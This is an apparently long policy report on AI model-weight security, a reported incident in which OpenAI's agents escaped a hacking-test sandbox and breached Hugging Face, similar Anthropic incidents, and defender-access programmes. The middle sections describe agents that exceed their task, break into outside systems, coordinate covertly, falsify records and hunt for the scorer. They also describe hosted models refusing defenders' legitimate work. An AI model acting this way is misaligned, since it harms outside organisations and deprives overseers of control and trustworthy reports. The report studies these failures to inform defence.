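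The chips also need new features. An ordinary AI chip takes instructions from a host computer, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the model. Under the standard, the chip would block the host's access to its memory, run only signed code and encrypt what it sends to other chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips meet only part of the standard, because their memory protection depends on the host's processor. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip.

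Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Secure buildings and a vetted workforce also take years. If chips and buildings took three years, a developer that first asked for them in January 2028 would not have them until 2031. The task force wants developers to start now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

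Cost is another reason to start early. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the US government first build small prototypes that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also securely house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

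Even a developer that met every requirement in the draft would have unsolved problems. It would need to screen outside data for material planted to corrupt its models, but no reliable method exists. Private companies can't investigate job applicants as thoroughly as a government can. The isolated network is designed for research and internal use, so it is unclear how a developer could sell access to an SL5 model. The draft treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as another kind of insider, but leaves the specific defences to later versions.

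### Where developers stand

Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier developers at roughly SL3. The two estimates are compatible if developers improved in between, but neither is based on a public audit. Thiergart said that developers' levels were not public and that she was giving her own estimate, and the essay doesn't explain how its author arrived at SL3.

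Developers' commitments don't guarantee adequate security. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the capability. Nevo objected that it recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models vulnerable to criminal syndicates. He also found that OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

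In 2025, Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against most thieves. But it did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 on that point. It has since gone further in other areas. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes an SL4 measure that allows only approved programs to run. The company also limits outgoing data, but it does so through the network, while SL4 requires limits in the hardware.

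A single security level doesn't show how a developer's defences vary across different kinds of attack. RAND's levels are cumulative, and a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. A developer with an SL4 limit on outgoing data but only SL2 screening for new staff is still vulnerable to a planted employee who can carry a disk out.

The essay focuses mainly on models that the public never sees. Developers keep versions without refusals for safety tests, and sometimes train a model to be as dangerous as possible to learn what an attacker could turn it into. A thief who took one of these models would not have to remove the safeguards. The essay proposes that developers protect such models more strongly than their public ones, at SL4 or above. OpenAI's framework already applies part of this principle by requiring extra safeguards during development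 for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company releases it. But an internal version that nobody evaluates may never be labeled "Critical".

### Leaks and lapses

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Technical information has leaked too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. According to Thiergart, an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which others regard as a leader in security.

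Anthropic had three lapses in March and April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In the first, a badly configured content management system, which holds a company's web pages and drafts, made information about Mythos Preview public before Anthropic intended. Rivals and attackers therefore learned of the model early but could not use it.

Later in March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The tool gives a model access to files and commands and organises its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this kind of design among the insights that developers may want to protect. Anthropic could correct the mistake that exposed the code, but people who had already read it would still know what it contained.

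The April lapse was probably the most serious. A group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company launched Project Glasswing and the restriction began. But the report describes people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

None of these lapses required a zero-day or a state's resources, and the fixes are well known. RAND's SL2 includes monitoring system configurations and reviewing suppliers' security, and SL3 calls for suppliers to be as secure as the developer. The lapses are therefore hard to reconcile with the essay's estimate that frontier developers are at about SL3. Anthropic may guard its weights much more closely than its web drafts, so the lapses are weak evidence of how easily someone could steal the weights. They are better evidence about the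 company's security culture, because they suggest that its routine checks did not keep up with its releases.

### What stricter security costs

Many researchers reply that strict security would slow their work so much that less careful rivals would overtake them. Thiergart wants developers to reach SL5 but shares part of this concern. She said that US government clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not American citizens, and that separating information as strictly as governments usually do would be prohibitively expensive. Engineers also don't want to move to a remote desert to work beside a data centre.

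The evidence on how much security slows research is mostly opinion, and neither of the two RAND studies measured the slowdown. Experts in both studies expected little disruption at the lower security levels and a great deal at the fourth and fifth. In the study of insights, they mostly agreed that the highest levels would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

A simple calculation shows why that missing number matters. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and stricter security slows its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the developer loses 1.2 months of its lead. If a theft let the rival catch up, it would lose all six. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If it slowed research by 25 percent, it would have to reduce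 that chance by more than 50 points.

This counts only the developer's own loss. The hospital would also suffer if criminals got the model, and it has no say in the decision. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which does the developer no harm in peacetime. Like the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model that bears a quarter of the loss, a developer that considers only its own lead will spend too little on security. Competition makes this worse, because the first company to accept the delay loses ground to rivals that carry on.

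Good design can make security less of a burden. RAND suggested that more employees could safely work with a model through software that lets them run it but not copy it. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the weight enclaves, but would let researchers, and AI models doing research, test new code quickly elsewhere on the isolated network.

Nevo proposes building the tools for SL5 now and using them only when a model needs them, which would cost money but would not slow research in the meantime. The timing would still be difficult, because if switching takes six months, a developer has to decide to switch six months before it has a model that states would go to great lengths to steal. Until the switch is complete, the model's weights have only the old protection.

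## When AI agents break into insecure systems

A developer's network has to contain the developer's own AI agents as well as keep thieves out. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't readily stop it. How a developer trains an agent largely determines whether it acts this way. Weak security lets it get further, because the agent needs a flaw it can use to leave the environment where it runs, and then other systems it can enter.

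An agent that breaks into outside systems can gain data, passwords and machines to run on. The machines matter most for loss of control. A developer can shut down an agent that runs on the developer's own servers, as OpenAI eventually did in July 2026. If an agent copied its model's weights to hijacked machines and ran there, only the owners of those machines could remove it, and they would have to notice it first.

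### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. They could still install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own network.

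Some of the test's tasks were broken. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent given an impossible task and a large computing budget had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

Signs of trouble appeared two months before the breach. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes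 it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest example of a failure to act, since the monitoring worked and staff identified the right test. The problem was therefore one of security culture as well as technology.

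METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest account of that behaviour, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

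The agents passed through several organisations' systems on the way, and each had a different weakness.

| System | What left it open | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store | Previously unknown flaws, and a login that many agents shared | Contact with each other and a route to the internet |
| A customer's account at a storage service OpenAI has not named | A password or key already exposed online | Somewhere to keep files |
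| A customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company | No login required, and a flaw in the application | A base outside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Users' credentials exposed online, and flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets | Administrator-level access to parts of its production systems |

The break-in at Hugging Face itself ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to high-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The damage to customers was comparatively small. According to Hugging Face's timeline, summarized in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to such tests.

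Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for answers. METR concluded, however, that many agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers but expected the automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that had not obtained them in the intended way. In METR's account, these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

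METR is the better source on the agents' motives because it could read their recorded reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from their commands. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. But METR's team had only six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long records, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records, although all the falsifications METR found were small trials.

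### Detection and response

Hugging Face cut the agents off a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected unusual activity on the company's research network. Agents there had taken control of a machine through a recently published flaw in Linux, an n-day like the one in the hospital's gateway. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and the companies realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

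Hugging Face had difficulty getting AI help partly because of the models it used. Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Using the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, the company did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026). METR's investigators met the same obstacle with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off its hacking filters for them, a step they called crucial. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack was over.

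OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, locked away the weights, and removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had worked. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI says in its report that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the monitors knowing what to look for, and an alert in June had not led anyone to stop the test. The new rules therefore require staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

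CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting gaps in a task's set-up, and that they did so more often as training went on. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in its public products. A reduction that large would matter a great deal, but it might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. In July, for example, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

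METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the period METR covered and could remove confidential information from its report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings.

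Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experiment by a student, Robert Morris, that spread across the early internet in 1988. But a court convicted Morris because he had intended his program to enter other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. If the law requires a person to have intended the break-in, it leaves a gap for cases where only an AI agent chose the target.

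### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

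Anthropic's failure was therefore simpler than OpenAI's. Its model was supposed to attack imaginary companies in an outside partner's test environment, but it could reach real ones. A perfectly obedient model might have done the same, since it was told to break in and had no reliable way to tell that the target was real. Better training would have helped more at OpenAI, where agents knew they were exceeding their task. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which avoids an argument with its partner but does not establish which of them made the mistake.

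*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-in. Anthropic had not noticed either. The earliest case dated from April, but the company found it only after it began its review on 23 July. It suspended its hacking tests the same day and told the organisations on 27 July.

Such incidents were rare. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. But at that rate, a developer that carried out a million such runs would expect about 43 to be affected. Two thirds of the organisations in Anthropic's small sample would not have told the company about such incidents.

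Lowenstein Sandler also cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, though that count also includes incidents other than break-ins at other organisations. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine the worst. Anthropic's experience supports systematic logging, because a company that has found no incidents may not have looked for them.

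### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute has since measured how often models go beyond their instructions in this way. According to The Next Web, it reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with something that other organisations install or rely on.

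The exercise took place in a simulation, so no real organisation was at risk, and OpenAI's hacking filters were off. The percentages therefore don't predict how often the public version of Astra would do this. The comparison also doesn't show that Astra was more than four times as inclined to overstep. A model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it tried no more often. This distinction hardly matters to a possible victim, but it matters to the developer, because a model that oversteps too readily needs different training, while one that is only more skilful needs stronger containment.

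### Whether better defences would have stopped the agents

Ordinary weaknesses gave OpenAI's agents much of what they needed in July. Without the exposed credentials and the application that required no login, they would have had to find another way to reach Hugging Face, and they might well have found one. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed failed, according to Forlini, and the agents then tried something else. In early July, OpenAI had also closed the routes it knew about, but agents got out again through a zero-day, which patching promptly could not have prevented.

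Denying an agent a base to work from is especially hard, because almost any machine will do. Suppose one in 1,000 applications on the internet is open to intruders and agents try 5,000 of them at random. The chance that they find at least one open application is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If a huge public effort halved the number of open applications, the chance would still be about 92 percent. The effort would protect the owners of the applications it secured but would do little to keep agents from finding a base.

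A particular target can do more to protect itself. The agents could get Hugging Face's private data only from Hugging Face, so its defences made a real difference to what they obtained. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a machine's credentials and tried to use them to reach more of the network, but Hugging Face's access limits stopped it. Agents running the research model got further by other means.

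Nobody has run the same agents against a better-defended company. The closest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's hardened but unmonitored network, which kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. Stronger defences might therefore have stopped the weaker of the two models involved in July. The result provides little evidence about the research model that did most of the work, and it suggests that a defence that stops one model may not stop its successor.

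Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. It was certainly a warning about containment, since hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task and their developer did not find out for more than a week. It is weaker evidence that the agents would have resisted shutdown, because METR saw activity fall sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and the agents were trying throughout to get a better test score.

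The best argument for strong security at outside organizations may be that it gives a second group of people the chance to notice an escape. Hugging Face had specialists and its own AI tools, and it ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The hospital's two network staff would have been much less likely to notice.

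## Giving defenders the strongest models first

The hospital has little chance of catching an intruder quickly, so it is safer if the gateway company fixes a flaw before anyone can exploit it. AI developers can help by giving software makers a strong new model before attackers have anything comparable. This kind of restricted release keeps the model from criminals and also lets software makers repair products that will still be in use when criminals get a similar model.

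### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

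Members may use the model to search their own code and open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) for flaws. They may also test finished programs without looking at the source code, and attack their own systems. Before the launch, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

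On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large maker of gateways might meet that standard, but a single hospital would not. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

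A member can fix a flaw in its own product directly, but flaws in other people's code take longer to fix. Anthropic has used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it usually sends what they find to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic adds a suggested fix where it can and tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

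Maintainers have had 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic makes it public. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. After a fix comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, which gives customers such as the hospital time to install the fix.

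Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone and that it needed better safeguards before it could release similar models widely. It has since widened access in steps. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. The program's models include the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

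### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's, though access was still carefully restricted. OpenAI had expanded its existing vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, according to TestingCatalog.

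In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents among the tier's uses. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky requests and can find zero-days and combine several exploits into one attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

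These tiers respond to a common complaint. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found leading models often refused their requests. Hugging Face had the same problem during the July break-in. A scheme that takes applications can help more of these people than one that starts with a short list of large companies, but its operator has to tell many more honest strangers apart from criminals. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by adding its own application tiers.

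### What early access did to disclosures

Glasswing is the easier programme to study because it gave a named group of firms access at a known time. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the flaws those firms disclosed with those disclosed by other firms over the same months. He combined the CVE list with a US and a Chinese database, for a total of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. His Glasswing group was the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

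Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-owned companies from all its models, so none of these firms could have joined at any point. His method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, so that permanent differences in size don't matter. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

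where N is the number of flaws in the firm's products published that month, and access is 1 once a firm has joined Glasswing and 0 otherwise. His estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms'. The average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this amounts to about 36 more.

Mosk also added Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too. Few of them publish CVE entries, and the nine in his sample contributed only ten flaws, so including them hardly changed the result. This part of the study is still essentially a comparison with China.

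His second comparison group consisted of 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. He ended that comparison in May because some of these firms might have joined Glasswing in June. Relative to this group, Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, and the increase was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only one of his two tests.

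Part of the difference is timing, since the largest increases came after May. The 26 firms may also be an imperfect comparison group, because Anthropic never named the other organisations that had access from April. One of the 26, Cloudflare, is listed as a Glasswing partner in Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which credits it with finding 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare had no published flaws in April or May, so it can't have affected the result much. But if larger firms in the group also had access, the 40 percent figure is too low.

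The 120 percent estimate may be too high for the effect of Mythos Preview, since Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's ordinary models either. Mosk also allowed for a separate change starting in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the adjustment also removes the increase in March, when some partners were already using Mythos. There is good evidence that disclosures rose, but "more than doubled" describes only the comparison with Chinese and Russian firms.

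Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms, so the extra flaws were not mainly trivial. The Glasswing firms were also not simply publishing old reports, since the median wait between reserving a flaw's CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The most direct sign that the model helped is that flaws firms said their own staff had found rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

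Mosk found no sign that so many discoveries had slowed repairs, though he had expected they might. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when a fix is ready. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median of one day. Both measures leave out flaws that firms have found but not yet fixed or disclosed.

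### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 other firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing group disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

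Both results can be true because the new disclosures were mostly flaws that attackers were not using. If disclosures triple while attackers use the same number of flaws, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use falls by two thirds.

The share of flaws with a known attack fell most for zero-days, and some of that fall was almost automatic. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone has used it in an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually discovered without one. As more discoveries come from reading code, the share has to fall, even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

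If early access were stopping attacks, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. Mosk didn't find a fall, but he looked at only six months. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. His data rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

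Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Compared with Chinese firms, the fall was statistically significant over one month but not over three, while compared with the 26 other firms, it was significant over three months but not over one. The Chinese comparison also depends on few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

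Anthropic also chose large American firms, many with big security teams, so a smaller company might get less from the same model. Mosk could see when a vendor published a fix but not whether anyone installed it, so a hospital that patched its gateway in April looks the same in his data as one that still hadn't patched it in July.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large software companies pay outside researchers who report flaws in their products. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, and after the launch they competed with company staff who did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for reporting at least one flaw in 2024.

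After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it. But they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' products, and were no more likely to stop work altogether. Firms outside the programme may therefore have gained from it, because researchers who used to search the code of Glasswing firms such as Microsoft were now searching theirs.

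The change was small for any one researcher. Those who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024.

### Where the queue formed

Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down seems to conflict with Anthropic's figures, which show a long queue. The table covers the open-source flaws that Anthropic's models have found. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which reproduced Anthropic's public count. The November figures come from a later version of that count (Anthropic, 2026).

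| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still outstanding in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without an announcement, and some of the flaws it reported without an outside check may not be real. But by November it had stopped counting many duplicates, so reports may have grown faster than the table suggests.

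Possible flaws first wait for the security firms to review them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of them as real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how many flaws it reports. Reported flaws then wait for maintainers to fix them. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, nearly six times as many as they had fixed, and some were already asking Anthropic to slow down in May. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait for review, but it would also add to the maintainers' backlog by sending them more reports.

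Mosk's figures on repairs miss these queues because they cover only flaws that someone fixed and disclosed, many of them in products from companies with paid engineers. Anthropic's figures cover open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work. Large companies may have a hidden queue too. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month or so, while Mosk's thirteen firms disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month.

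Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. The security firm VulnCheck found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The maintainers may have learned of those flaws from people who meant no harm, but an attacker with a good model could find such flaws too.

Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the findings had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it could not check. The first complaint still largely holds. On the second, Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding, but doesn't let outsiders judge the thousands of findings that are still secret.

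Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave it 57.2 on a test of writing exploits, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it was probably well ahead at that. The test did not measure how well models find flaws, so it doesn't settle whether he was right.

### Small operators are left out

Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The operators with the weakest defences, such as a hospital with two network staff, are the least likely to be chosen and would have the least time to use the model if they were.

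Giving vendors the models first is reasonable for flaws in widely sold products. If the gateway company fixes a flaw, it can protect several thousand customers at once, while a hospital that finds the same flaw still has to wait for the company to fix it. OpenAI also lets approved security companies build its models into products that other organisations already use (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

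This answer doesn't help with weaknesses that only the hospital has. The gateway company can't see that a former nurse's account still works or that someone forgot to change a default password.

### Help may come too late

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI came close much sooner with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 120 of 898 flaws and Mythos Preview for 157. OpenAI's public version blocked some dangerous requests, so attackers did not get all of that ability at once.

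If a volunteer takes eight months to fix a flaw that Mythos found in April, the defenders' head start may end before the fix is ready. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix. But few of the flaws it had reported by then had been fixed, so the average probably reflects the quickest repairs.

A late fix still protects against everyone who attacks afterwards. Some Glasswing partners also have the model write fixes and check new code before release, and flaws caught before release don't need a patch later. These benefits will last after attackers get equally strong models.

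The shorter deadlines that start in January may lead a company with idle engineers to act sooner, but they don't give a volunteer more hours. If Anthropic published details after 30 days while a project was still working through its queue, attackers could use them before a fix existed. Anthropic's promise to pace its reports reduces that risk, but pacing also leaves more flaws unreported for longer. More money and staff for maintainers would ease this trade-off, and a model better at finding flaws would make it worse.

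### Companies choose who is protected

In effect, Anthropic and OpenAI decide whose software gets repaired first. Anthropic has given general reasons for its choices but not a full list of members, so outsiders can't check whether it favours its customers or business partners. The countries in the June expansion were friendly to the United States, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a private company.

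The exclusion can also hurt people outside those countries. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in routers and cameras, which attackers use to build networks of infected devices. As in Varian's example of hijacked computers, the owner of a vulnerable router in Europe may not notice that attackers are using it against somebody else.

But if a Chinese vendor had Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could learn about many more flaws in equipment used around the world before anyone fixed them. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. Researchers outside China can partly avoid this problem by searching the routers themselves and reporting what they find to the maker, without giving the maker the model. They already report many flaws in Chinese products, though the maker still has to produce a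 fix.

Some selection is also hard to avoid, because each new member gives intruders another possible way in, as Anthropic's reported lapse with a contractor in April showed. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. That body would still have to turn people away, but it would have less to gain from choosing who gets access.

### Access can be withdrawn

In June 2026, the month Glasswing expanded abroad, the US government showed that it could cut off foreign users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in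 allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

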